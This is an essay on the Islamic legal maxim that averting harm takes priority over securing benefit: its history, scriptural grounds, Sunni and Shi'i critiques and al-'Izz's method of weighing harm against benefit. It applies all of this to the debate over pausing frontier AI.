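# Averting harm before securing benefit: the Islamic legal maxim, its limits, and the case for pausing frontier AI

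## The maxim and the question of pausing AI

"Averting harms takes priority over securing benefits" is a rule of Islamic law for cases in which one act could bring both benefit and harm. Jurists call such a rule a legal maxim (*qa'ida fiqhiyya*), a short general statement drawn from many particular rulings. The textbook cases for this one are modest, such as a quarrel between neighbours over a window.

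Artificial intelligence now poses the same kind of conflict on a much larger scale. The most capable AI systems may help researchers cure diseases and may make whole economies richer, but they may also cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how likely that is. Read literally, the old rule seems to require stopping the work, because it puts averting harm before securing benefit. That argument is not obviously wrong, but it is too quick, partly because many jurists hold that the rule applies only when the harm and the benefit are comparable. To judge how much of the argument holds, one has to know what the rule means and how much weight a rule of this kind carries in Islamic law.

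### The wording and its place among the maxims on harm

In Arabic the maxim is درء المفاسد مقدم على جلب المصالح, *dar' al-mafasid muqaddam 'ala jalb al-masalih*, "warding off harms is put ahead of bringing in benefits". *Mafasid* (singular *mafsada*) can also be translated as "corruptions", and *masalih* (singular *maslaha*) as "interests". Some jurists write *awla*, "more fitting", instead of *muqaddam*, and *manafi'*, "advantages", instead of *masalih*. In *Qawa'id al-Fiqh*, Kamali gives a version with both *awla* and *manafi'* and places it among the early maxims of the Hanafis, one of the four Sunni schools of law.

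Sunni jurists group their maxims under five major ones: matters follow the intention behind them, doubt does not remove certainty, hardship calls for relief, harm must be removed, and custom has legal force. Dar Al-Ifta is the Egyptian state body that issues fatwas, which are non-binding opinions from qualified jurists. Its *Islamic Legal Maxims* lists the priority of averting harm as the last of five rules under "harm must be removed". That maxim rests on a saying of the Prophet Muhammad that people must neither inflict harm nor return it.

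The maxim's best-known codified form is article 30 of the Mejelle, the civil code that the Ottoman Empire compiled from Hanafi law in the late nineteenth century. Hooper, in *Ottoman Civil Code*, translated it as "Repelling an evil is preferable to securing a benefit." Article 26 permits a private injury to prevent a public one, and the drafters gave the example of the authorities barring an incompetent physician from practice. Under articles 27 to 29, a judge should remove a severe injury by means of a lighter one and choose the smaller of two evils. These four articles weigh one harm against another, while article 30 makes the harder comparison of a harm with a benefit, and the drafters gave it no example or limit.

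### What a legal maxim is, and who collected them

The Arabic word for a maxim, *qa'ida*, literally means a base. *Uncovering the Bedrock* (Abu-Ghudda, 2021), a primer on maxims, distinguishes them from the principles of legal theory (*usul al-fiqh*). Jurists use those principles to derive law from the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, for instance by reading a command as creating an obligation, whereas a maxim states the substance of the law directly. Jurists also distinguish a maxim, which applies across many areas of law, from a *dabit*, a rule confined to one subject such as ritual purity or inheritance, though they have not kept to the distinction very strictly.

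Jurists reasoned from general principles before anyone collected them as maxims. Abu-Ghudda retells a debate that al-Shafi'i (d. 820), founder of another of the four schools, recorded with his teacher al-Shaybani. Al-Shafi'i held that if a man takes someone else's log and builds a thousand-dinar building on it, the building must come down if the owner insists on having the log back. Al-Shaybani then asked whether a man who takes someone else's silver thread and stitches his own belly with it must take the thread out. Al-Shafi'i said no, and the audience shouted that he had abandoned his position. He answered that the cases differ because a man may lawfully demolish his own building but may not lawfully reopen his own wound. Nobody cited a maxim, but the exchange depended on the general principle that an owner can reclaim his property unless doing so requires a forbidden act, and on the shared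 belief that a jurist who cannot treat like cases alike has lost the argument.

The first collections were bare lists. Al-Dabbas, a Hanafi in Iraq, compiled seventeen maxims, and al-Karkhi (d. 952) extended the number to thirty-nine by Kamali's count. The most important work for weighing harm against benefit, *Qawa'id al-ahkam*, came three centuries later from the Shafi'i jurist al-'Izz ibn 'Abd al-Salam (d. 1262). He was a preacher in Damascus who went into exile in Cairo after criticising the emir of Damascus for colluding with the Crusaders, and he probably dictated the book in Cairo, at a newly built college. Sheibani (2020), in *Innovation, Influence, and Borrowing in Mamluk-Era Legal Maxim Collections*, argues that he made benefit central to a philosophy of law, whereas earlier writers had given it a marginal place in their chapters on analogy. Al-'Izz then tried to show, maxim by maxim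 and ruling by ruling, how the law secures human interests. His Maliki student al-Qarafi (d. 1285) copied long passages of the book without naming it.

Later collections are better organized. Al-Subki (d. 1370) set out to rework an earlier Shafi'i compilation and put the five great maxims first. Al-Suyuti (d. 1505) drew on al-Subki and others and ordered the maxims by standing, starting with the five, then forty other general maxims, then those on which scholars disagree. Ibn Nujaym (d. 1563) wrote a similar collection for the Hanafis, as al-Subki and al-Suyuti had for the Shafi'is, and Dar Al-Ifta counts some twenty-five commentaries on it. The Ottoman commission that drafted the Mejelle took its maxims largely from Ibn Nujaym and his school, and placed ninety-nine of them before the main body of the code.

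### Whether a maxim alone can ground a ruling

Because jurists distilled the maxims from existing rulings, they have long argued over whether one may derive a new ruling from a maxim. The commission that drafted the Mejelle thought not. In its report to the Grand Vizier, which Hooper also translated, it said that a judge may not rule on the maxims alone, without more explicit authority. It considered them useful for connecting scattered questions and fixing them in the mind. Al-Hamawi, who wrote a commentary on Ibn Nujaym, opposed issuing fatwas on the basis of maxims and attributed the same view to Ibn Nujaym, whose collection the commission had drawn on.

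Dar Al-Ifta gives three reasons for this caution. Maxims hold for most cases but have exceptions, and the case before the judge may be one of them. Many maxims are also drawn from too few rulings to give confidence. Finally, deriving a ruling from a maxim is somewhat circular, because a statement that only summarizes existing rulings cannot be independent proof of another.

Al-Qarafi disagreed. Kamali reports that he held a judge's decision to be reversible if it violates a generally accepted maxim, which gives maxims much more than a teaching role. Others on this side reply that an exception to a rule does not invalidate the rulings that properly fall under it. They also object that if a jurist may cite a maxim only where a legal text already covers the matter, as the strict view requires, maxims can never help with anything new. Many scholars take a middle position. They hold that a maxim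 from the Qur'an or the Prophet's sayings has the force of its source, while one that jurists worded themselves has less, though how much less is disputed.

Abu-Ghudda thinks the two camps are partly talking about different maxims. Early jurists who argued from principles tended to use narrow or undisputed maxims, while the warnings come mostly from later writers, who faced many maxims of uneven quality. He thinks a jurist can rely more heavily on a maxim when no school has answered the question and the new case closely matches settled ones, but should rely on it less the broader it is, because broader maxims have more exceptions. He adds that a statement like "the shari'a is concerned with attaining benefit and repelling harm" does very little to decide an actual case, since it takes a long chain of reasoning to get from it to a ruling.

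The priority of averting harm goes further than that statement because it ranks the two aims. But it is nearly as broad, and jurists wrote its wording, even if they derived its parent maxim from a saying of the Prophet. No manual of any school contains a ruling on training an AI model, which makes a maxim attractive. But a possible harm to all of humanity has no close parallel in cases about leases, logs and drains. A jurist who agrees with the commission would want a text or a close analogy before ruling on a pause. One who follows al-Qarafi could rely more on the maxim, but would still have to show that AI is not one of its exceptions.

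### Benefit and harm

Al-'Izz defined benefit and harm broadly in the *Qawa'id al-ahkam*. Benefits are pleasures and joys and whatever brings them about, and harms are pains and griefs and whatever brings them about, in this life or the next. Because the definitions include causes, a jurist can count an act as harmful for what it leads to, even when the act itself is painless. Painful surgery is therefore a benefit, and stolen wealth is a harm even though it brings pleasure.

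Jurists weighing harms and benefits also consider the next life. Islamic law distinguishes how a matter stands before a court from how it stands before God. Abu-Ghudda gives the example of a man who picks up lost property meaning to keep it. If the evidence suggests that he meant to look after it for the owner, the judge will not hold him liable for accidental loss, but he is still liable before God and sins if he does not put things right. Jurists count this as a real harm even though no court can detect it. A jurist weighing a new technology would therefore ask how it affects people's worship and honesty as well as their health and income.

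A benefit must also be a good that the law recognises, not just something a person wants. Abu-Ghudda mentions a Muslim who loses useful contacts at work because he refuses alcohol. The loss may be real, but the law does not accept it as a hardship that would justify drinking, so the contacts are not weighed against the prohibition.

Once both terms are this wide, almost any act will contain some of each. IslamOnline's Arabic article *قاعدة درء المفسدة مقدم على جلب المصلحة بين القبول والرفض* cites al-'Izz as saying that pure benefits and pure harms are both few, and adds that some come at once and others only later. The maxim therefore cannot mean that one must avoid any act with harm in it, because nobody could then eat, build or trade.

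### The neighbour's window

A man wants to put a new window in his wall. It would give him light, but it would overlook the part of the next house where the women of the family live and work unveiled. In the short version that teachers give, he may not open it, because preventing harm to the neighbour's privacy takes priority over his gain in light.

The Mejelle's chapter on neighbours has a fuller and more complicated treatment. An owner may do as he likes on his own property as long as he does not cause "great injury" next door. Under article 1202, a window that overlooks a kitchen, a courtyard or the head of a well causes great injury, because women frequent these places. The court will order the owner to end the injury, which he can do by building a wall or partition, but it may not force him to close the window. The drafters cited article 22 here, under which necessity extends only as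 far as it must, but not article 30.

So the owner has to remove the harm whether he wants to or not, but he keeps his light. This part of the code doesn't give light much weight anyway. A neighbour who builds so as to block one of a room's two windows has done no great injury, while one who leaves a room too dark to read in has. The code requires closing only where nothing less will remove the harm. If someone digs a cesspit near another person's well and fouls the water, he must remove the injury, and he must close the pit only if he cannot.

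Article 1203 adds a limit relevant to any argument from uncertain harm. If the window is too high to see through without help, the neighbour cannot have it removed by claiming that the owner will probably climb a ladder and look. The drafters cited article 74, which gives no weight to mere supposition. A nineteenth-century judge would have had little trouble telling such a supposition from a real danger, but much of the disagreement about AI is over which harms are real dangers and which are mere supposition.

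### Frontier AI, and what a pause would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their generality matters for the maxim because the abilities that make a model useful in one field may also make it dangerous in another. A program that only reads X-rays can be judged on that task, but a frontier model that helps a chemist look for a drug can also write software, persuade people and plan. Developers first train such a model, using very large amounts of computing power, and then release it to users, and harm can arise at either stage.

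A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability, by one developer alone or by agreement among several. Hospitals and laboratories could go on using the models they already have. A halt on release alone would still let developers train stronger models privately. In the window case, a pause would be like an order to keep the window shut until the partition is up, which is more than the Mejelle's judge could order but much less than bricking it up permanently. A conditional pause begins only if a stated event occurs, such as a test finding a dangerous ability for which the developer has no adequate safeguard, and ends when the developer has met a stated requirement. Pacing means deliberately slowing development without halting it, for instance by testing longer before each new model. The calls of 2026 to halt or slow frontier AI differ in which of these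 they ask for, and so in the benefits they would give up. A full pause would forgo any cures that only a stronger model could have found while it lasted, whereas pacing would delay such cures by some months or years.

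## Why jurists put averting harm first, and who disagrees

The Ottoman drafters who made the maxim article 30 of their code gave no reason for it, though it needs one. Someone who avoids losing a thousand dinars and someone who gains a thousand both end up a thousand dinars better off than they would have been, so it is not clear why a jurist should put avoiding the loss first. Al-Suyuti and Ibn Nujaym derived the maxim from the rule that people must not inflict harm. But that rule only requires people to remove harm, and does not settle whether they must do so when it means giving up a benefit.

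Jurists therefore looked for evidence that God, whom they call the Lawgiver, cares more about keeping people from what he has forbidden than about getting them to do what he has commanded.

### The saying about commands and prohibitions

Most of them find that evidence in a saying that al-Bukhari and Muslim, compilers of the two most respected Sunni hadith collections, report from the Prophet's companion Abu Hurayra. The Prophet told his followers to avoid what he forbade and to do as much as they could of what he commanded, so only the command is limited by what people are able to do.

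*Examining the Sunni Hadith Evidence for the Priority of Averting Harm over Securing Benefit* (2024), by Ali Kamali (not the Kamali who wrote *Qawa'id al-Fiqh*), Hossein Saberi and Alireza Abedi Sar-Asia, sets out how Sunni commentators argued from this. Ibn Rajab (d. 1393) observed that God, out of mercy, dropped many duties because people found them hard, but gave nobody similar leave to do what he had forbidden. When he did allow forbidden food, it was to keep a person alive, not for pleasure. Ibn Hajar al-'Asqalani (d. 1449) added that people must avoid what is forbidden even when that is hard, but owe a duty only within their ability. He concluded that the Lawgiver pays more attention to prohibitions than to duties.

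Modern manuals repeat the argument. Al-Burnu, whom IslamOnline quotes, writes that averting harm "mostly" comes first, unless the benefit outweighs the harm, because the law is more concerned that people avoid what is forbidden than that they do what is commanded. Abolqasem Dastourani (2025) notes in *Explaining the Qur'anic Indications of the Maxim "Averting Harm Takes Priority over Securing Benefit"* that al-Suyuti and Ibn Nujaym had already used the word "mostly" (*ghaliban*), so that nobody would think the priority held in every case.

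Ibn Nujaym also cited a much stronger saying, that leaving an atom's weight of what God has forbidden is better than the worship of all jinn and humans. If the Prophet said this, it nearly settles the matter. But Ibn Nujaym named no source, and Ali Kamali and colleagues could not find the saying in any Sunni hadith collection. They found a similar version in one later book, but that version also lacks a chain of transmitters, the list of names scholars use to judge whether a report is genuine. So the case depends mainly on the report from Abu Hurayra.

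### The bath and the wine trade

Al-Burnu illustrates the maxim with the neighbour's window and two other standard cases. A woman who must take the full ritual bath but has nothing to screen her from men postpones it, because undressing in front of them is a harm. The law also bans trade in wine, narcotics and pork, even though the trade is profitable.

Both cases support the priority less than they first seem to. The woman can bathe as soon as she finds a screen, so her case shows only that a jurist will accept a delay to avoid a harm, not that he should give up the benefit. The Qur'an first said that wine's harm exceeds its profit and later forbade it, so a jurist doesn't need the maxim to ban it. A jurist deciding whether to ban a new trade also can't learn the answer from one that scripture has already banned.

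The bath is the stock case closest to a pause on frontier AI, because supporters of a pause also want to delay a benefit until a safeguard is in place. But the comparison is imperfect, because a bath is just as useful two days later, while a patient who dies waiting for a drug never benefits from it.

### What leniency about commands shows

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the law is more lenient about commands than about prohibitions, but the Moroccan legal theorist Ahmad al-Raysuni denies that this shows which matters more. In an essay published by IslamOnline, whose title translates as *Securing Benefits and Averting Harms: The Root and the Branch*, he points out that refraining is simply not acting, which anyone can do without strength, money or tools. Carrying out a command takes effort and means, which people may lack. On his reading, the Prophet mentioned ability only for commands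 because people's ability to refrain doesn't vary.

Suppose a hospital tells its nurses never to leave the drug cabinet unlocked, and to see as many patients as they can. The instruction about patients has a limit because nobody can see them all. That doesn't mean patients matter less than the cabinet, and a nurse who sees someone collapse while the cabinet is open should run to the patient.

Ali Kamali and colleagues, who write from a Shi'i standpoint, raise five objections of very unequal weight to the Sunni inference. They question Abu Hurayra's reliability, which will not persuade a Sunni jurist, for whom a report in both al-Bukhari and Muslim is about as secure as a report can be. They suggest that "as far as you are able" may qualify the prohibition as well as the command, and they cite a version in al-Suyuti's handbook on hadith that attaches the phrase to the prohibition. That would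 weaken the Sunni argument, but the two main collections attach the phrase only to the command. They then argue that even if the phrase belongs to the command alone, this only reflects ordinary speech, since people say "do what you can" about a task and hardly ever about abstaining.

Their last objection is much harder to answer. Someone caught between a duty and a prohibition can usually perform the duty or respect the prohibition, but not both. He needs to know which matters more, and he can't learn that from a statement about ability.

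The defender's best reply draws on Ibn Rajab. If ability were the only consideration, the law would excuse people only from what they cannot do, but it excuses much more. A traveller in danger could often manage the full prayer, yet the Qur'an lets him shorten it. The law makes no comparable allowance for theft when honesty is inconvenient. Ibn Hajar's remark that people must avoid forbidden things even when doing so is hard also counts against al-Raysuni, since it means that refraining can take effort. The law does seem stricter about prohibitions than about commands, and some difference in weight between them would explain that.

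This gives the maxim limited support. The hardships Ibn Rajab had in mind fall on the person who owes the duty. He shows that such hardship excuses a person from a command sooner than from a prohibition, but not that a prohibition outranks a good that other people badly need. In a stock example from the Shi'i literature, a rescuer can reach a drowning person only by crossing land he has no right to enter, and no jurist tells him to stay off it. The benefits that people expect from AI, such as cures, go mostly to people other than the developer, so Ibn Rajab's argument does little to show that a developer should forgo them.

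### Other reports and the Qur'an

Defenders of the maxim also cite other hadiths. In one, the Prophet told his wife 'A'isha that he would have pulled down the Ka'ba, the shrine at Mecca, and rebuilt it on Abraham's foundations with an eastern and a western door, if her people had not so recently left paganism. He gave up a real benefit for fear of shaking the faith of new converts. In another, 'Umar, later the second caliph, asked permission to kill a man who was undermining the community from within. The Prophet refused, so that people would not say that Muhammad kills his companions. The commentator al-Nawawi (d. 1277) used the Ka'ba report to show that when one cannot both secure a benefit and avoid a harm, one starts with the more important. Ali Kamali and colleagues think this reading undermines the case for the maxim. In both reports the harm was plainly larger than the benefit, and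 any sensible person would have avoided it without a maxim. In their view, such reports show that the weightier side should prevail, whether it is the harm or the benefit.

They more easily answer arguments from reports that contain no conflict. Ibn Hajar noticed that the pledge of allegiance to the Prophet consisted almost entirely of prohibitions. He took this as a sign that abstaining comes first, and added that abstaining is easier than acting. Ali Kamali and colleagues reply that the order in which a speaker mentions things doesn't show which prevails in a conflict, and that if ease were the test, people could drop even the gravest duties. They also point to a morning prayer, cited by defenders of the maxim, in which the worshipper asks for the good of that day and then for protection from the evil of that day and what follows it. If word order decided the matter, this prayer would count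 against the maxim.

Dastourani, who teaches at the seminary in Mashhad, did the same for the Qur'an. He found that writers had cited at least twenty verses from twelve chapters in support of the maxim. His study is the fullest statement of the scriptural case, but he does not say that the case succeeds. For each verse, he lists what a reader must accept for the argument to work, and he offers these lists as groundwork for later criticism.

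One of these verses tells believers to say *unzurna* instead of *ra'ina*. Early Muslims used to say *ra'ina* to ask the Prophet to attend to them. According to the commentators, some of the Jews of Medina, in whose language the word sounded like an insult, began using it to mock him. *Unzurna* meant much the same, so the believers avoided the harm and gave up almost nothing.

A better example is the truce of Hudaybiyya, when the Prophet and his followers set out on a pilgrimage to Mecca and turned back. Entering the city would have meant a battle, and the Qur'an mentions believers living there whom the pilgrims did not know about and might have killed. Turning back meant giving up a large benefit for the time being, but the pilgrimage could wait, and a battle would have endangered innocent people.

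The strangest of the proofs is the angels' question to God in the second chapter of the Quran. When God announced that he would place a deputy on earth, the angels asked why he would choose a creature who would spread corruption and shed blood. Defenders say that the angels were assuming the priority of averting harm, and that God did not correct this assumption. Dastourani notes that the argument needs several premises, among them that the angels' reasoning is authoritative and that the appointment mixed benefit with harm. Defenders must also explain why God went ahead with the appointment. They have to say that a higher wisdom can override the priority, which implies that a wise judge may sometimes accept a harm for the sake of a good.

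Nearly all of these arguments assume that God's rulings track benefits and harms, that both were present in the case at hand, and that the ruling extends beyond that case. Many also rely on the doctrine of "blocking the means" (*sadd al-dhara'i'*), by which a jurist may forbid an innocent act because it leads to a harmful one. Jurists disagree about how far that doctrine goes. A few arguments depend on deriving law from the order of words, or from stories such as the one in which Moses' mysterious companion damages a boat and kills a boy.

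### Ibn Taymiyya and the priority of commands

Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328), a Hanbali jurist, thought this ranking was the wrong way round. In a long discussion that al-Raysuni quotes, he states as a rule that, as kinds of act, doing what God commands is greater than avoiding what he forbids, and neglecting a command is worse than committing a forbidden act. He held that people earn more reward for performing duties than for abstaining from sins, and more punishment for neglecting duties than for sinning. He gave twenty-two arguments for this, and concluded that obeying commands is the root and the purpose, while abstaining is a branch that serves it.

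His opponents had a good argument from piety. The Arabic word for it, *taqwa*, comes from a root that means guarding oneself, so it seemed natural to say that religion consists above all in keeping away from evil. Ibn Taymiyya answered that nobody had ever defined piety as mere avoidance. He quoted an early definition by Talq ibn Habib, in which the pious person obeys God in hope of reward and also gives up disobedience in fear of punishment. He then turned to the verses that describe the pious, which mostly list things they do, such as believing, praying, giving to orphans and travellers, keeping their promises and being patient in hardship.

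The theologian Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) had already put the underlying idea more sharply. Religious obligation consists of doing what one should and avoiding what one should not, and he held that God wants the doing for its own sake. He argued that if God had mainly wanted people not to do wrong, he need not have created anyone, because nobody did wrong before creation. Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim compared commands to food, which people live on, and prohibitions to the medicine and restricted diet that a sick person needs.

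A defender of the maxim can accept much of this. Al-Razi shows that avoiding harm cannot be the whole purpose of creation, but it doesn't follow that one may do harm whenever it serves that purpose. A driver whose only aim was to avoid a crash would stay at home, yet one who sets out to get somewhere still brakes when a child runs into the road. Ibn Taymiyya's rule also compares kinds of act, and a kind can rank higher while many acts within it rank lower. Murder is far worse than missing a voluntary prayer, whichever kind ranks higher. His twenty-two arguments for ranking commands above prohibitions therefore don't settle individual conflicts, but neither does the general ranking of prohibitions that al-Burnu and Ibn Hajar rely on.

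### Al-Raysuni on the root and the branch

Al-Raysuni takes his terms from Ibn Taymiyya, but he is more worried about the maxim's effect on people. He recalls questioning it in passing during a lecture in Jeddah. In his closing remarks, the chairman complained that the audience had always believed that averting harm comes first, and that the speaker had overturned that belief. Al-Raysuni was pleased that someone had understood him.

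Al-Raysuni mainly objects to a saying popular with preachers, "emptying comes before adorning", which means that a person must clear out vices before acquiring virtues. He cites advice that a student should purify his heart of deceit, envy, false belief and bad character before he begins to study, and asks what such a student would have left to gain from knowledge. He thinks that acquiring the good is what pushes out the bad. The Qur'an says that good deeds take away bad ones, that prayer restrains people from indecency, and that alms purify those who give them, and nobody waits to be pure before praying.

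He finds the same order in al-Shatibi (d. 1388), the Andalusian theorist of the purposes of Islamic law, who wrote that the law protects people's interests in two ways, by establishing them and by warding off whatever would damage them. Al-Raysuni takes establishing them to be the larger part, because an interest has to exist before anyone can protect it.

The practical complaint is that Islamic movements and parties have built their agenda around the maxim. They put so much energy into fighting vice, heresy, secularism, Zionism and dictatorship that they have little left for building anything. Al-Raysuni doesn't object to those fights in principle, but he says that a quarter of the movements' attention would be plenty, and that less would be better. His complaint concerns how activists divide their time, not how a judge should rule when one act brings both good and harm, so it bears only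 indirectly on whether the maxim is sound. The maxim could be right about such conflicts and still do damage when people apply it where there is no conflict.

He concedes more about conflicts between harm and benefit than his title suggests. He accepts that many harms are grave enough to avert first, even if some benefits are lost, provided people can do without those benefits. He says the law sometimes stresses a particular harm because of its circumstances, much as a sick man may think of little but medicine and diet for a while, and adds that he was in that state himself as he wrote.

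For ordinary cases he follows al-Shatibi, who discussed a man who wants to marry when honest income is scarce and who may end up supporting his family partly by doubtful means. Al-Shatibi advises him to marry and to guard against wrongdoing as far as he can without undue hardship, arguing that if people refused marriage on such grounds, they would end up abolishing it. He says the same of seeking knowledge and of attending funerals where one may encounter things the law disapproves of.

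Both sides of the AI debate could use this passage. A developer can say that al-Shatibi would have him build something useful and take precautions along the way. A critic can answer that al-Raysuni himself makes an exception for harms that are grave enough, and that a catastrophe fits that exception better than a doubtful wage does. Al-Raysuni does not say how grave or how likely a harm must be.

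### Four readings of one sentence

Shi'i jurists have generally been more sceptical of the maxim than Sunni ones. Ali Kamali and colleagues overstate this slightly when they say that Shi'i jurists reject its authority. In *A Reflection on Treating "Averting Harm Takes Priority over Securing Profit" as a Maxim*, Mirza-Mohammad Vaezi (2016) lists several who used it. One of them, al-Khu'i (d. 1992), cited it when he ruled that if either a pregnant woman or her fetus may die, one saves the woman.

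Vaezi notes that many jurists set harm (*mafsada*) against advantage or profit (*manfa'a*), where one would expect benefit (*maslaha*). Most treat the words as interchangeable, but Vaezi thinks they are not. Fasting, alms and pilgrimage require a believer to give up comfort or money, so they involve loss (*darar*), yet the law counts them as benefits. A loan at interest brings the lender a profit, but the law counts it as a harm. Distinguishing harm from loss and benefit from profit splits the maxim into four claims, and Vaezi asks whether each holds generally.

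He rejects the claim that avoiding a loss always comes before making a profit. Merchants know that some of their stock will spoil or fall in price, but they trade anyway because they expect to gain more than they lose, and no sensible person tells them to stop. Avoiding a loss does not always come before other kinds of benefit either. People should not wash for prayer or fast if doing so would injure them, but the law also requires people to fight in a jihad, where they may be wounded or killed.

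Most jurists read the maxim as setting harm against benefit, which in practice means a forbidden act against an obligatory or recommended one. Vaezi thinks that this version holds in two cases. The first is when the benefit is only recommended, because the person then misses an optional good deed at worst. The second is when he can fulfil his duty in some other way, since he then has no reason to go near the forbidden act. It fails as a general rule because, as al-Na'ini (d. 1936) objected, harms and benefits vary in size, and a large benefit can easily outweigh a small harm. Al-Na'ini added that, even when the two are the same size, nobody had proved that averting harm comes first. Other critics hold that failing to do a duty is itself a harm, in which case there is harm on both sides.

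The maxim survives as a general rule only when harm is weighed against profit. Vaezi supports this rule with a story about Zayn al-'Abidin, the fourth Shi'i imam. A wife he had divorced falsely claimed that he still owed her dower, and the governor of Medina told him to swear an oath or pay. He had his son pay her four hundred dinars. When his son asked whether he was in the right, the imam said that he was, but that he revered God too much to swear by him. A truthful oath is merely discouraged, yet he gave up a large sum to avoid one. Vaezi infers that one should give up money all the more readily to avoid something God has forbidden.

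The story can't establish a strict obligation, as Vaezi partly admits, because the imam was being more scrupulous than the law demanded. The rest of the argument is sound, but it applies to fewer cases than the maxim's wording suggests. "Harm" here means an act that the law has already forbidden or discouraged, and "profit" means material gain. That covers the wine trade but not the decision to train a stronger AI model. No text has classed such training as forbidden, and many of the hoped-for gains, such as saving lives, are benefits in the law's own sense as well as profits.

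Vaezi also answers an objection that applies to any uncertain danger. Al-Khurasani (d. 1911) argued that "harm" and "benefit" in the maxim mean established harm and benefit, so a merely possible harm has no claim to priority. Al-Khu'i likewise doubted that harm takes priority when both the harm and the benefit are only possible. Vaezi replies that reason does give weight to serious possibilities. A man with good grounds to fear that he has cancer may spend millions of tomans to find out. This is a fair reply, but the man is paying for a diagnosis, so the example shows only that a possible harm can justify the cost of investigating it. Showing that it justifies giving up the benefit would take a further argument.

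When the two sides really are equal, Vaezi gives a different reason for holding back. Suppose a patient cannot tell whether taking a medicine or leaving it is better. Some jurists tell him to abstain and others say he may choose freely, so by abstaining he satisfies both. Vaezi calls this the better course but not an obligatory one. Sunni theorists had a similar dispute over what happens when a harm equals the benefit that would justify a ruling. Al-Zarkashi (d. 1392), whom IslamOnline quotes, reports that most of them thought the harm cancels the justification, and that they cited the priority of averting harm. Al-Razi and al-Baydawi thought the justification survives, but they would not act on it either. They did not need the maxim to reach that conclusion, because equal weight on both sides gave them no ground for preferring one.

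## The condition that harm and benefit be comparable

Al-'Izz ibn 'Abd al-Salam, the Shafi'i who made benefit and harm the basis of the law in his *Qawa'id al-ahkam*, told jurists to estimate both, and he gave a harm no advantage over a benefit of the same size. If averting harm always came first, jurists would not need to estimate the benefit, because finding any harm would be enough to forbid the act. Many later jurists gave averting harm some priority, within limits that varied among them.

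### Al-'Izz's four steps

Al-'Izz gave his instructions in the *Qawa'id* and again in a short abridgement, *al-Fawa'id fi ikhtisar al-maqasid*. Together they come to four steps:

1. If the jurist can find a way to avert the harm and secure the benefit together, he does both.
2. If he cannot, and the harm is greater, he averts the harm and accepts the loss of the benefit.
3. If he cannot, and the benefit is greater, he secures the benefit and accepts the harm.
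4. If the two are equal, he may sometimes choose between them and sometimes suspend judgment.

A jurist needs the maxim only when he cannot find a way to both avert the harm and secure the benefit, and finding one can take ingenuity. Mahmud Jabir and Dhiyab 'Aql (2005), in *Conflict and Preponderance between Benefits and Harms in Islamic Legislation*, describe a pilgrim who will miss that year's hajj if he stops for the night prayer, because he would reach the plain of 'Arafat too late. Some jurists said he should skip the prayer, and others said he should pray and miss the hajj. Jabir and 'Aql prefer the answer that he should pray as he travels, in the form the law allows to people in danger. If someone may pray that way to protect a little property, he may certainly do so to save his hajj. The pilgrim's conflict is between two benefits, but a jurist can look for the same kind of solution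 when one side is a harm. Jabir and 'Aql note that the Hanafis work in the opposite order and look for the weightier side first.

In the abridgement, the rules for unequal cases are symmetrical. When the benefits outweigh the harms, "we do not mind" committing the harms, and when the harms outweigh the benefits, we do not mind losing the benefits. IslamOnline observes that al-'Izz lets a harm prevail because it outweighs the benefit, not because it is a harm.

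Al-'Izz was more careful than "we do not mind" suggests. He insisted that a harm remains a harm even when someone is right to accept it, as in cutting off a diseased hand or pulling an aching tooth. The law permits a person to break an oath for a good reason but still requires an act of expiation, which he explained as making up for the harm of the broken word. So a jurist who accepts a harm for a larger benefit may still owe something for it.

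His treatment of truces shows how the verdict on one kind of act can change with the amounts of harm and benefit. A truce with a non-Muslim enemy saves Muslim lives and protects Muslims' rights, but he held that it also leaves unbelief in place. He therefore allowed a truce of four months and ruled out one of more than a year, because the harm would by then be too large. He said jurists disagreed about the lengths in between because those cases could fall on either side. But if the Muslims are in dire need and afraid, a truce may last ten years, because refusing it would do great harm.

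The rule for ties appears in the *Qawa'id*, where al-'Izz added that people may disagree about how much one harm differs from another. The abridgement has no rule for a benefit that equals a harm. If two benefits or two harms are equal, it allows a person to choose between them or, in some cases, to draw lots.

Knowing that harm and benefit are equal is different from not knowing how large they are. For a jurist who doesn't know, Jabir and 'Aql quote al-'Izz's advice not to go ahead with something whose benefits and harms are hidden until it becomes clear that it has a benefit free of harm or greater than the harm. Al-'Izz also wrote that people must investigate when they cannot tell which side is larger, so they cannot just wait. Those who investigate and get it wrong are rewarded for their intention, and God forgives the mistake.

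### Wine and gambling

Al-'Izz cited Qur'an 2:219 for the case where harm is greater. In that verse God instructs Muhammad to tell people who ask about wine and gambling that both involve great sin and some benefits for people, but that the sin is greater than the benefit. Jabir and 'Aql count the profits of the wine trade and the gambler's winnings among the benefits. The harms they list are the loss of reason, quarrels and hatred, and neglect of God and of one's duties. Al-'Izz commented that God forbade wine and gambling because their harm is greater than their benefit.

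In the answer, God acknowledges the benefits, compares them with the sin, and gives the result of the comparison as the reason. If every harm came before every benefit, mentioning the sin would have been enough. On al-'Izz's reading, then, the most famous text about an act with both good and bad effects is a lesson in weighing them.

The verse is weaker evidence against those who give priority to averting harm than this suggests, because it concerns a case in which the harm is greater, where every version of the maxim gives the same verdict. A jurist who would put averting harm first even when the harm is equal to the benefit, or slightly smaller, can accept all of al-'Izz's reading. That may be why people on both sides cite the verse. The Egyptian jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi (d. 2022) used it to illustrate the priority of averting harm. Muhsin, Amanullah and Zakariyah do the same in *Sub-Maxims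 Related to the Prevention of Harm Before Occurrence*, but they limit that priority to cases in which harm and benefit are equal.

Cases in which the benefit takes priority are better evidence for weighing, because an automatic priority for harm cannot explain them. Muhsin and colleagues report that al-'Izz identified sixty-three. In one, a person under threat may speak words of unbelief to save his life, provided he keeps his faith in his heart. A defender of automatic priority could correctly reply that this person is also averting a harm, his own death, but most serious benefits can be described in the same way. Al-'Izz himself wrote that neglecting a benefit God has made obligatory is a forbidden harm, and that refraining from a harm God has forbidden is an obligatory benefit. When both descriptions fit the same choice, a rule that ranks harms above benefits cannot decide it, and the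 jurist has to ask how much is at stake on each side.

### "Usually" and "unless the benefit outweighs it"

Al-Suyuti and Ibn Nujaym said only that averting harm "usually" comes first, and they gave exceptions in which a larger benefit prevails, such as a lie told to reconcile people who have quarrelled. Al-Burnu's modern manual *al-Wajiz* adds the condition that the benefit must not outweigh the harm. Averting harm comes first in all three of his examples, the bath, the wine trade and the window, so they don't show how much larger a benefit has to be to take priority.

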